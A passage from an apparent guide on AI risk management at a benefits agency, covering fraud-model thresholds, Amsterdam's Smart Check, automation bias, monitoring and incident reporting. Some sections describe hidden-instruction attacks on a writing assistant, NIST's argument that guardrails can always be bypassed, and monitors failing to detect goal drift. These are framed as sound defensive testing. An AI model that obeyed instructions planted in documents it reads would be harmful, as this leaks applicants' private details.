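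**Cost-benefit analysis** adds up all the gains and losses in money. Suppose each of the 800 frauds would have cost the agency €3,000, so stopping them saves €2.4 million. If nobody reviews the flags, 4,950 honest people each go without €600 for a time. The agency repays them later, so its own accounts show hardly any loss and the model looks excellent. If the analysis counts €600 of harm for each person, the harm totals €2.97 million, which is more than the model saves. If the agency reviews each of the 5,750 flags once, at €50 per review, the harm falls to €600,000 and the net benefit is about €1.5 million. The method is useful for comparing designs like these, but the result depends heavily on the price put on a week without income. It also ignores who suffers the losses unless the analyst gives some people's losses extra weight.

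Absolute limits seem best for protecting individuals and groups from the worst harms, provided there are good grounds for where they are set. The "reasonably practicable" rule can then lower the risk further than the limits require. An agency could sensibly use both, and keep cost-benefit analysis for choosing between designs that meet both.

All four rules are open to the objection that the people who bear the risk seldom set the limit. The agency chooses the percentage and the process to compare against, judges what is practicable and puts a price on the harm. The manager who must sign off the residual risk is unlikely ever to depend on the agency's payments.

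Applicants asked to set the limit might choose zero, and taxpayers, who would pay for the undetected fraud, should be heard too. Legislators could weigh both interests, but they rarely decide such details, so officials usually set the limit. Before doing so, officials could at least ask applicants what chance of six weeks without income they would accept in return for stopping 800 frauds. They would need to ask separately the 20% of applicants who face a 1.8% chance even with the review, because the other 80%, who face a 0.8% chance, could easily outvote them.

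## Building mitigation in before launch

The benefits agency has now listed the hazards, estimated the harm and formed some idea of how much harm it will accept. It next has to change the project to keep the harm within that limit. Most of these changes cost less the earlier the agency makes them. Changing what a flag triggers means rewriting a paragraph at the idea stage, but by launch it can mean a new contract, new software and retrained caseworkers.

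Amsterdam found a serious fault in its welfare AI, Smart Check, late in the project. The city began designing the system in 2019. In March 2022 its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients, called for the experiment to end. The first bias test came two months later, and the city stopped the project only in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some of that money paid for evidence that nobody had when the council objected, about which groups the model would wrongly flag. A single case also can't show how much organisations generally save by making changes early.

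Removing a hazard usually works better than warning people about it, though warnings are popular partly because they avoid the cost of removing it. In the agency's first design, a flag stops payment with no further check. The agency could print "most flagged applicants are honest" beside every flag, but staff would have to read the warning, believe it and have time to act on it every time. If payments instead continued until an investigation was finished, protecting honest applicants would not depend on staff heeding a warning. The agency would pay 800 fraudulent applicants for six more weeks, which at €600 each comes to €480,000 a year if it recovers none of the money.

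### What 13 frameworks recommend

Saeri and colleagues collected the mitigations that existing frameworks recommend. They picked 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, without a systematic search, and extracted every mitigation. They drafted categories from four of the documents, tested them on the rest and revised the categories three times. They also tried using language models for the extraction, but the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted mitigations, so people did the extraction.

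The result was 831 measures, of which 815 fitted into four categories.

| Category | Measures | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Comparing error rates between groups before launch |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Naming a director who can stop the project |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Telling applicants why payment stopped and how to appeal |
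| Technical and security | 101 | Preventing the model from changing payment records |

Testing and auditing was the most common of the 23 subcategories, with 127 measures, followed by risk management with 125. Staged deployment, which means launching to a few users first, and protections against conflicts of interest had only eight measures each. Model alignment, meaning technical methods that make a system follow human intentions, had nine. Only five of the 13 documents covered users' rights and ways to seek redress, which matter to someone whose benefits have stopped.

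These counts are a poor guide to what works, because Saeri and colleagues did not assess effectiveness or cost. Two documents, NIST's generative AI profile and a British government paper, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, so the totals partly reflect how finely those two divide their advice. The documents also concentrate on organisations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose models, and pay less attention to buyers and affected communities. No subcategory is devoted to deciding whether to use AI at all or to setting the terms of a purchase contract, so an agency that only worked through the list could miss these two steps, which are its cheapest opportunities to reduce risk.

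### Setting the gates

A *gate* is a point that a project may not pass until a named person has approved specified evidence. The agency might set five gates before launch.

| Stage | Decision | Mitigation | Evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Does the agency need a model, and what may a flag do? | A list of permitted and forbidden uses | A comparison with simpler checks | Director of benefits |
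| Purchase | Can the agency test and control the product? | Rights to test, keep data and hear of changes | Draft contract and trial results | Head of procurement |
| Data | Are the past cases fit to learn from? | Correcting, adding or discarding cases | Records of origin, coverage and labelling | Head of data |
| Building | What should the model predict, and when should it flag? | A suitable target and threshold, and limited permissions | Errors at several thresholds | Director of benefits |
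| Testing | Is the residual risk acceptable? | Repairing, restricting or stopping the system | Test results by group and a pilot | Director of benefits, after independent review |

An approval gate is useful only if the approver can refuse and the agency has set the pass mark in advance. For high-impact AI in the US government, the Office of Management and Budget requires the person who accepts the risk to sign for it and to receive any comments from the independent reviewer. The signature records who made the decision, but does not ensure that the decision is good.

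### The idea

A new model should have to beat both the organisation's current process and a realistic alternative. The agency could run a payroll check on last year's applications. If the check found half of the fraud with few errors, the agency would have to justify the model by the other half alone.

A team that starts by asking how to make fraud detection fair is unlikely to consider hiring more staff instead or building a different kind of algorithm. Amsterdam had forecast that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled discussing whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

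If the agency goes ahead, it should write down what the model may and may not be used for. For example, the model might be allowed to select applications for a caseworker to review, but not to stop payments, set the amount of a benefit or supply scores to the police. Scores are easy to reuse, so any new use should go back through the first gate.

Early consultation can lead to mitigations that are easy to make, even when it doesn't lead to agreement. After hearing from the Participation Council, Amsterdam reduced the number of variables it planned to use and left out age.

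### Purchasing

A buyer has most of its bargaining power before it signs, so the contract should already contain the rights it will need later.

When a US agency cannot see a high-impact system's code, model or data, the budget office's memorandum allows two other ways to test it. The agency can query the system and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test cases and get the results back. Querying the system seems safer, because in the second method the supplier runs the test and sees the cases. The memorandum recommends checking that suppliers do not train their systems on the test data. A buyer can make this check easier by holding back a second set of cases that the supplier never sees.

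The memorandum also recommends that agencies keep sufficient rights to their data and to any improvements, such as cleaning and labelling. Suppliers should need express permission before using the data to improve their commercial products. Years of investigated and labelled cases may be worth more to the benefits agency than the model. If the supplier owned the labels, the agency could not easily move to a competitor.

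Finally, the buyer needs to know when the product changes. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, issued a standard clause for large language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause gives suppliers seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards or degrades performance, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The government can run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Without that rule, a supplier's standard terms might override the protections in the contract.

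The clause is a good starting point for other buyers, but it has gaps. If the notice came a week after a change to the agency's writing assistant, about 1,900 letters could already have gone out, assuming 100,000 a year. The supplier is also the first to judge whether a change is material. The clause covers only products built on language models, so it would not apply to a conventional fraud model. In its own contract, the agency could ask for notice before every change and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. A small agency may not get all of this, or may have to pay for it.

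### Data

Before training a model, the team needs to know where each record came from, whom the records cover and who labelled them. Amsterdam's Smart Check shows why. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of all benefit recipients, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

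The agency could test its labels by giving the same 200 old cases to two investigators who cannot see each other's answers. If they often disagree about what counts as fraud, the model will learn the habits of whoever handled each case. Clarifying the definitions and relabelling the cases would then help more than using a more advanced model.

Poor coverage is harder to fix. Investigating a random sample helps, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some taxpayers this way. But at a fraud rate of 1%, the benefits agency would find only about 20 frauds in 2,000 applications. That is too few to train a model on, though the sample is still useful for checking one. Random checks also burden honest people, so the agency should keep paying people while it investigates them.

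At the gate review, the head of data should be able to say which groups the records cover poorly. If nobody knows, the project is not ready to move to the next stage.

### Building the model

The choice of what to predict can matter as much as the data. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared about 148 million US tax returns with 780,000 audits and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not collect data on race, so leaving race out of the selection process did not prevent the disparity.

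Much of the gap arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-income workers. The IRS's main audit programme for these claimants looked for overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues used data from nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate a system that looked for the largest total of unpaid tax instead. With the same number of audits, it would have selected Black claimants at a lower rate than others and detected more unpaid tax. The audits would have cost more, however, because more of them would have examined business income. The simulation does not show how taxpayers or auditors would respond to the change.

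The benefits agency must similarly choose what its model predicts. A model that predicts any error on a form will tend to flag people with complicated lives, while one that predicts money lost to deliberate fraud might find fewer but larger cases, which would take longer to investigate.

The team must also choose a type of model. Amsterdam chose one whose predictions people can trace to particular data. This made the model easier for outsiders to examine, but it did not make it fair. A simple, traceable model is still a sensible first choice if a more complex one performs only slightly better.

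Permissions need the same care. The fraud model needs to read applications and add a flag, but it does not need to change payment records. The writing assistant should have access only to the file of the applicant it is writing to, and a member of staff should send the letter. These limits hold even when a model makes a mistake nobody predicted.

### Correcting unequal errors

If a model wrongly flags one group more often than others, the team can adjust it. Amsterdam's first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. In response, the city *reweighted* the training data. Among past cases labelled worthy of investigation, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. It did the reverse for cases labelled not worthy of investigation.

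In tests, the two groups then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the correction widened the gap between full-time parents, who were already wrongly flagged more often, and other people. In the live pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other people, the opposite of the original problem. Lighthouse Reports did not find a clear cause for the reversal. The pilot covered only about 1,600 applications, so chance may have played some part.

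Chen and Li (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, found that the bias mitigation methods they tested were zero-sum, with gains for disadvantaged groups linked to losses for advantaged ones. Earlier research on image and language tasks had found that such methods made groups more equal by lowering performance for everyone. When Chen and Li applied the leading method only to disadvantaged groups, it showed potential to help them without harming others or reducing overall performance.

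At the benefits agency, a zero-sum correction might replace the two false-positive rates, 9% in the group and 4% for everyone else, with a single rate of 5%. That would spare 792 people in the group and wrongly flag 792 more people outside it, so the total number wrongly flagged would stay at 4,950. But on the earlier assumptions, about 129 people would lose their homes instead of 152, because people in the group are more likely to lose their homes when payments stop.

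That is a good argument for the correction, although the extra 792 people might disagree. It would be better to find out why the model makes more mistakes about the group, since improved data could reduce them without adding others. Lawyers should also check the method, because treating applicants differently according to their group may be unlawful.

### Choosing the threshold

The fraud model gives each application a score, and the agency decides how high a score must be to trigger a flag. Raising this threshold reduces the number of both correct and false flags.

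| | Current threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 600 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 400 |
| Honest applicants wrongly flagged | 4,950 (5%) | 1,485 (1.5%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 29% |
| Weeks of missed payments if each flag stops payment | 29,700 | 8,910 |

With the stricter threshold, the agency would miss 200 more frauds but spare 3,465 honest applicants six weeks without income. At €3,000 per fraud, this would cost €600,000, or €173 for each honest applicant spared. The change is worthwhile if the six weeks would do more than €173 of harm to each of them. The delayed payments alone are worth €600 per applicant, so the stricter threshold is clearly better.

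The two thresholds are much closer in net benefit if caseworkers review every flag. As before, we assume that caseworkers confirm every fraud, wrongly confirm about a fifth of the honest cases and cost €50 per review. The current threshold then leads to 1,000 wrongful stops and the stricter one to about 300. If each wrongful stop causes €600 of harm, both options have a net benefit of about €1.5 million. A small change in the estimated harm would therefore determine which threshold is better, and testing the model cannot provide that estimate. Caseworkers might also wrongly confirm a larger share of honest cases under the stricter threshold, because the honest applications still flagged would be the ones that looked most like fraud.

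Setting a limit in advance would help here. Under the 1% limit on wrongful stops, the current threshold narrowly fails and the stricter one passes comfortably.

The decision maker should also see the results by group. Suppose the stricter threshold cuts the rate of wrongful flags to 3.5% in the disadvantaged group and 1% elsewhere. That gives 693 and 792 people, the same total of 1,485. Both rates are lower than before, but honest people in the disadvantaged group are now 3.5 times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged, up from 2.25 times. I think the agency should accept this, because no group is worse off and the disadvantaged group's rate falls most in absolute terms, but it should keep working to reduce the difference.

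Data scientists often choose the threshold, sometimes by keeping the software's default. They can calculate the table, but they have no special authority to decide how many honest people should lose income to catch one fraud. The director should make that choice after hearing from applicants, fraud investigators and the finance department, and give written reasons for it. Elected representatives should see the decision too. In Amsterdam, city councillors learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

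In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, researchers who studied benefit recipients call for vulnerable groups to take part in developing such systems. This can be difficult when people object to the whole project. Paul de Koning, who managed Smart Check's pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have supported it. Asking such a group to help choose a threshold may look like a way of avoiding its main objection, so the agency should first properly answer whether to use the model at all.

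### Testing before launch

The basic test uses *held-out data*, meaning cases that the team kept out of training. Recent cases are best, because the model will be used on future applications. If the team adjusts the model after every test, it will gradually fit the model to the test cases, so the agency should keep one final set that it uses only once.

Testing a model for fairness between groups requires choosing a measure, and the choice can change the result. Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, compared with 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, the flag was wrong for 39.6% of Dutch people and 33.3% of non-Dutch people. The model looked unfair to non-Dutch people on the first measure and to Dutch people on the second. When the true rate of problem applications differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot produce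 equal results for them on every measure.

Amsterdam chose the first measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That was reasonable, and the benefits agency could use something similar, since its main concern is what happens to honest people. The agency should choose its measure before it sees the results, and take the list of groups from its hazard analysis. Amsterdam's own bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children, so it could not have revealed the problem for parents.

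According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute concluded that assessing bias alone may not be enough to evaluate discrimination risks, and that regulators should consider the broader context. A model with equal error rates across groups could still use data that an agency had no good reason to collect.

In *adversarial testing*, testers try to make the system fail. They might change one answer at a time on a fraudulent application until the model stops flagging it. With the writing assistant, they might hide an instruction in an applicant's letter and see whether the assistant reveals someone else's details. The agency should have people who did not build the system do this testing, and give them enough time, since a few failed attempts to break the system are weak evidence that it will hold up.

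A *pilot* then tests the system on real applications. Smart Check had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. In the pilot, it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. It also led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible because problem cases were far more common in the training data than in real life.

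The pilot also had a design flaw. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The benefits agency could avoid this by first running the model silently, with no effect on payments, and then using it for a random half of applications while the old process handled the rest. Before starting, it should set the pilot's length and the results that would end it. Some of Amsterdam's team wanted about another 12 months to refine the model, but the official in charge of social affairs stopped it. Another official might well have given them the time, because no rule had been agreed beforehand.

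### Documentation

Each gate depends on documents that someone outside the team can follow. Two common formats are the *datasheet*, which describes how a dataset was created, whom it covers and what it is unsuitable for, and the *model card*, which gives similar information about a model along with its test results, ideally broken down by group. Teams should start both early, because by the testing stage few people remember the reasons for earlier decisions, such as deleting records from the dataset.

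Mehta and colleagues criticise model cards for describing one model at one moment. They give the example of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that combined several models and responded to user feedback. A card for each model would not have explained how the whole system behaved. They think impact assessments such as Canada's leave out the design details that might explain the effects they describe. They favour documents that teams update throughout a system's life, with a log of changes and the reasons for them.

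This criticism applies more to the writing assistant than to the fraud model, which is a single model with one task. But even a simple system's documents can go out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still states that it can judge better than staff which applications deserve investigation, and that it reduces unnecessary investigations. The pilot had contradicted both claims almost two years earlier. Someone who read only the register could conclude that the city had abandoned a successful system.

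A short change log would prevent this. Whenever the agency changes the data, model, threshold or permitted uses, it should record what changed, who approved it and which test results no longer apply.

### When the team only buys AI

A team that buys a finished product has no data or building stage of its own, so it should test before it buys. The agency can ask several suppliers to run their models on the same past cases, then compare error rates by group before it signs with any of them. Suppliers' datasheets and model cards are useful, but the test cases they describe may look nothing like the agency's applicants. If a supplier will not reveal who its training data covers, the agency should treat that as an unknown risk and test more groups.

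The buyer still makes some of the most important decisions, including what the product is for, what a flag triggers and what the product can access. The buyer should also insist on seeing the scores and setting the threshold for a flag itself, because a supplier whose product returns only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" has already decided how to balance missed frauds against wrongful flags.

Some AI arrives as a new feature in software the agency already has, so there is no purchase at which to review it. Administrators should therefore keep such features off until a named person has approved a use and seen a trial. Updates need a shorter version of the same process. The agency can keep a fixed set of test cases, run them on each new version and compare the results with those from the previous version.

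A small buyer of a mass-market product may be unable to change the model or the contract, but it can still limit how it uses the product. For example, an agency could let staff draft general letters with a writing assistant but keep applicants' files out of it. If the supplier also refuses test access and notice of changes, the agency should be prepared not to buy.

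## Keeping risk down after launch

The benefits agency now launches its fraud model with the stricter threshold and has a caseworker review every flag. The agency's assessment describes the system as it was on the day of the last test, and it starts to go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

A recession can change what honest applications look like, and a supplier can replace its model. Caseworkers may also check less as they get used to the flags, and fraudsters may learn which answers get through. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST. They report that even rigorously tested models do not always perform in real use as the tests predicted. Banerjee and Raju likewise treat risk as changing throughout a system's life.

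### Starting small

After a successful pilot, the agency can still expand in steps. It might use the model on 10% of applications for eight weeks and thoroughly investigate every flag. That covers about 1,540 applications, and based on the tests, the agency would expect about 23 wrongful flags. If it finds 70, the false-positive rate is about three times the expected rate, and the agency should stop expanding.

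A rise in wrongful flags from 1.5% to 2% would add only seven or eight cases, which could easily be chance. The early stages therefore protect against large failures, but the agency would detect small ones only through later monitoring. It could also keep handling a random 5% of applications under the old process for the first year, so that it can still compare the two.

### Monitoring with alarm levels

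Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds. The examples here are for the benefits agency.

| Kind of monitoring | What the agency could track |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Flags per week, and errors by group in a random sample |
| Operations | Late payroll data and system failures |
| Human factors | Time spent on each flag, and how often caseworkers overrule the model |
| Security | Hidden instructions in applicants' letters |
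| Compliance | Uses of the score that the agency has not permitted |
| Large-scale impacts | Debt and evictions among people whose payments stopped |

Tracking these figures helps only if someone has to act when one goes wrong. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations need baselines and fixed thresholds for deviation that trigger a review. Some said it was unclear what to do after spotting an anomaly.

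The agency can set its alarm levels with simple statistics. The stricter threshold produces 2,085 flags a year, or about 40 a week. If applications arrive evenly, chance alone would produce 53 or more flags in a week once or twice a year, and 60 or more about once in ten years. The agency might give an analyst two days to look for a cause when the count reaches 53, and at 60 stop flags from affecting payments until the director has seen an explanation.

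A weekly alarm can miss slow drift. If the false-positive rate rose from 1.5% to 2%, the agency would get about 50 flags a week, usually too few to set off either alarm. Over a quarter, it would get about 645 flags instead of 521, far more than chance would explain, so it makes sense to monitor both weekly and quarterly totals.

More flags could also mean more fraud, so the agency still needs to know which flags are correct. Rao and colleagues found that true answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. *Prediction-powered risk monitoring*, one of the methods that Banerjee and Raju review, combines a few true answers with many machine-generated answers and limits the rate of false alarms. The agency would still have to investigate some randomly chosen applications to get the true answers.

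*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that a monitor reading only a system's own record sometimes cannot tell whether the system has drifted from its goal. The agency has an everyday version of this problem, since no analysis of its database will show which applicants recorded as fraudulent were honest but never appealed.

### What human review can and cannot catch

The stricter threshold wrongly flags 1,485 honest people a year. If caseworkers clear 80% of them, 297 people lose payments, but if they clear only 40%, 891 do. The model and the written procedure are the same in both cases, so an assessment that only lists "human review" as a mitigation misses a threefold difference in harm.

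Both results meet the agency's overall limit of 1%, or 990 people. But if caseworkers clear 40% of honest people in every group, about 416 of those harmed belong to the disadvantaged group, or 2.1% of its honest applicants. The agency would notice the weak review only if it applied the limit to each group.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not point out. A caseworker who confirms a wrongful flag makes an error of commission. Reviewing flags cannot correct omissions, because caseworkers never see the 400 frauds the model missed.

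In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

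Legal decisions raise similar problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to decide pretrial cases from a case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the algorithm's, so they could not tell when to step in. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

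People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases (143) and the cadets in 3.9% (20). The cadets' training may explain their lower rate, but they differ from the public in other ways too. The agency should measure both mistakes, because rejecting a correct flag lets a €3,000 fraud through.

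The agency can't predict from these percentages how its own caseworkers will behave. Most experiments are short, while a caseworker may see thousands of flags over several years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design studies of this repeated exposure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and the agency controls much of the interface and accountability.

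### What makes review work

Reviewers need enough time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. The stricter threshold cuts the workload from 23 flags per working day to about eight, which saves about €183,000 a year at €50 per review. If the agency spent that money on longer reviews, and this raised the share of honest people cleared from 40% to 80%, 594 more people would keep their payments. At €600 of harm each, that would prevent about €356,000 of harm.

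Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. Confirming a flag should take at least as much explanation as overruling it, and a caseworker who overrules many flags should not need a manager's permission each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test of responsibility called *tracing*, which requires that the system's behaviour lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A caseworker with a target of 60 cases a day would fail that test, even if their name were on every decision.

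Reviewers need independent information, because those who see only the model's score and the data behind it tend to repeat its mistakes. The caseworker could phone the applicant or get a current payslip. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. To do this, the agency would need to mix some unflagged applications into the review queue, because reviewers would otherwise know that every case in it had been flagged. Explanations of the model's reasoning are less dependable, because they can increase over-reliance and help mainly when checking the output is much easier than doing the task unaided.

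Reviewers need feedback on their mistakes. Each year, the agency could add 100 closed cases of proven honest applicants to the queue, disguised as new flags. If caseworkers clear 80 of them, the true rate at which they clear flagged honest applicants is probably between 71% and 87%. If they clear 40, it is probably between about 31% and 50%. The agency should include proven frauds too, or a caseworker who cleared everything would get a perfect score. It should tell staff that the queue contains test cases, but not which ones they are.

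The International AI Safety Report suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system. Caseworkers should therefore know that only 29% of flags are correct. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to let overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, but awareness seems unlikely to help much if a caseworker has five minutes to review a flag and no payslip to check it against.

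Having a person approve every decision also takes a lot of staff time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two less time-consuming forms of oversight, in which people watch for exceptions or review overall performance, and recommends combining them according to the stakes. The agency's staff might approve each decision to stop a payment, spot-check letters and review totals monthly. With monthly totals alone, the agency would discover harm to an individual too late, perhaps after an eviction.

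### Appeals and correction

An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and can restore payment immediately. If payments stop for six weeks and an appeal takes eight, a successful appeal comes too late to help with the rent. The agency could keep paying during an appeal, at least when the applicant might lose their home, and recover the money if it confirms the fraud. The letter should give a specific reason, such as "our records show wages from this employer in March", because an applicant can't rebut a vague one like "irregularities in your application".

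As the hazard analysis showed, appeal figures understate the agency's mistakes. They can also make a weak review look almost as good as a strong one. Suppose caseworkers confirm all 600 frauds the model flags, and one in ten wrongly stopped applicants appeals and wins. If the review clears 80% of the honest people flagged, the agency stops 897 payments and loses 30 appeals, or 3% of the stops. If the review clears 40%, the agency stops 1,491 payments and loses 89 appeals, or 6%. The true shares of wrongful stops are 33% and 60%.

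When an appeal succeeds, the agency should also look for other people with the same problem. If an applicant wins because the payroll data was a month old, the agency should find everyone flagged using that data and restore their payments without waiting for them to complain. It should correct the records too, before anyone trains a new model on them.

### Responding to incidents

Suppose the payroll feed fails and the agency wrongly stops 300 payments in a week. The agency should first stop the flags from affecting payments, then make the missed payments, and only then look for the cause. The person on duty needs authority to take the first step without a meeting. Before repairing anything, staff should save the model version, the data and the logs, because a quick repair can destroy evidence.

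The agency also needs a fallback in case the model becomes faulty. It could return to its old manual checks, which wrongly stopped 1,500 payments a year, or about 125 a month. Or it could pay everyone and check later, which would let through about 50 frauds a month that the model would have flagged, worth €150,000 in total. Either may be better than running a faulty model, but manual checks are possible only if trained staff still remember how to do them. A short practice run each year would show whether they do.

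### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. Serious incidents include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Discrimination against a whole group might count, but one wrongly stopped payment probably would not.

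The provider must report as soon as it establishes that a causal link exists or is reasonably likely. The Act also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider (or sometimes the deployer) becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

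The provider must report a death even if it only suspects a link to the AI system. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could hide the causes. An agency that buys its model will often see the harm before the supplier does, so the contract should set how quickly each must tell the other.

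The duty's starting date is unclear. The European Union's July 2026 amendment kept Article 73's start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to December 2027 and August 2028. A provider could argue that the duty has no systems to apply to until then. The amendment also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the postponed rules apply, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

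The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Even modest incidents are therefore worth reporting, since five agencies with the same supplier might each mistake a shared fault for an isolated problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be, so the reporting duty may still miss important cases.

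### Controlling changes

A small change can invalidate a careful assessment, so the agency should decide in advance which changes need new tests. Correcting a spelling mistake on a screen needs none, but a new data source, threshold or model version should go back through the testing gate, with results reported by group. A series of small changes is harder to judge because each one looks harmless. If the approval expired, perhaps 12 months after launch, the agency would have to reassess them together.

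Where possible, staff should make one change at a time and keep the previous version ready to restore. If the agency lowers the threshold and replaces the payroll feed on the same day, it will struggle to tell which change caused a jump in flags. Security repairs sometimes can't wait for a full test, so the agency could allow urgent ones immediately but require the missing tests within a week.

### Attackers and the NIST proof

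Systems that take instructions in ordinary language need especially frequent updates. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it said supports replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents the proof, which concerns *guardrails*, the rules and filters meant to stop an AI system from answering forbidden prompts. It adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent set of mathematical rules that a machine can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

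Vassilev starts from the fact that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, so the statement "no program of n bits or fewer can print this prompt" must be true of some forbidden prompts. If a checker could prove the statement for one of them, a program could search through every possible proof until it found such a proof, then print the prompt. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement. For large n, the checker therefore cannot prove the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of some.

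Vassilev concludes from this that some prompts will get past any finite set of guardrails. That step is weaker than the theorem, because the truth the checker misses concerns the length of a program, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that truth. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is useless, but it lets no attack through. The conclusion is plausible for guardrails that must let ordinary requests through, but the published argument does not fully establish it. Real systems also limit the length of prompts, so in principle someone could list every forbidden one. Vassilev gives a version of the theorem for this case and points out that nobody has the resources to test every prompt within the limit.

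The proof does not show how common successful attacks are, how hard they are to find, or how to carry them out. Vassilev also cites more persuasive practical evidence, research from 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

NIST advises organisations to have red teams constantly look for new attacks, to update the guardrails against whatever they find, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. Updated guardrails are still finite, so the theorem applies to them too. Vassilev aims to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

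The agency's fraud model takes form answers rather than prompts, so hidden instructions are mainly a risk for the writing assistant. Guardrails may miss an instruction hidden in an applicant's letter, but if the assistant can access only that applicant's file, it cannot reveal anyone else's details.

### When AI acts as well as advises

If the agency turns its writing assistant into an AI agent that can change addresses and send repayments, staff will no longer be able to catch every mistake before it takes effect.

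As with the fraud model, narrow permissions are the best protection, and the payment system should enforce them. The permissions should also limit how fast the agent can act. If the agent sends 200 repayments of €600 an hour and someone notices a fault after 30 minutes, €60,000 has gone out. A cap of 20 repayments an hour would reduce that to €6,000.

Each agent also needs its own identity, linked to a responsible person. If an agent works through a caseworker's account, nobody can later tell whether the agent or the caseworker changed an address. Rao and colleagues note that identifiers for agents are not yet standardised or mature, but an organisation can at least give each agent a separate account on its own systems. The log should record what the agent did, on whose instruction and with which version of the model.

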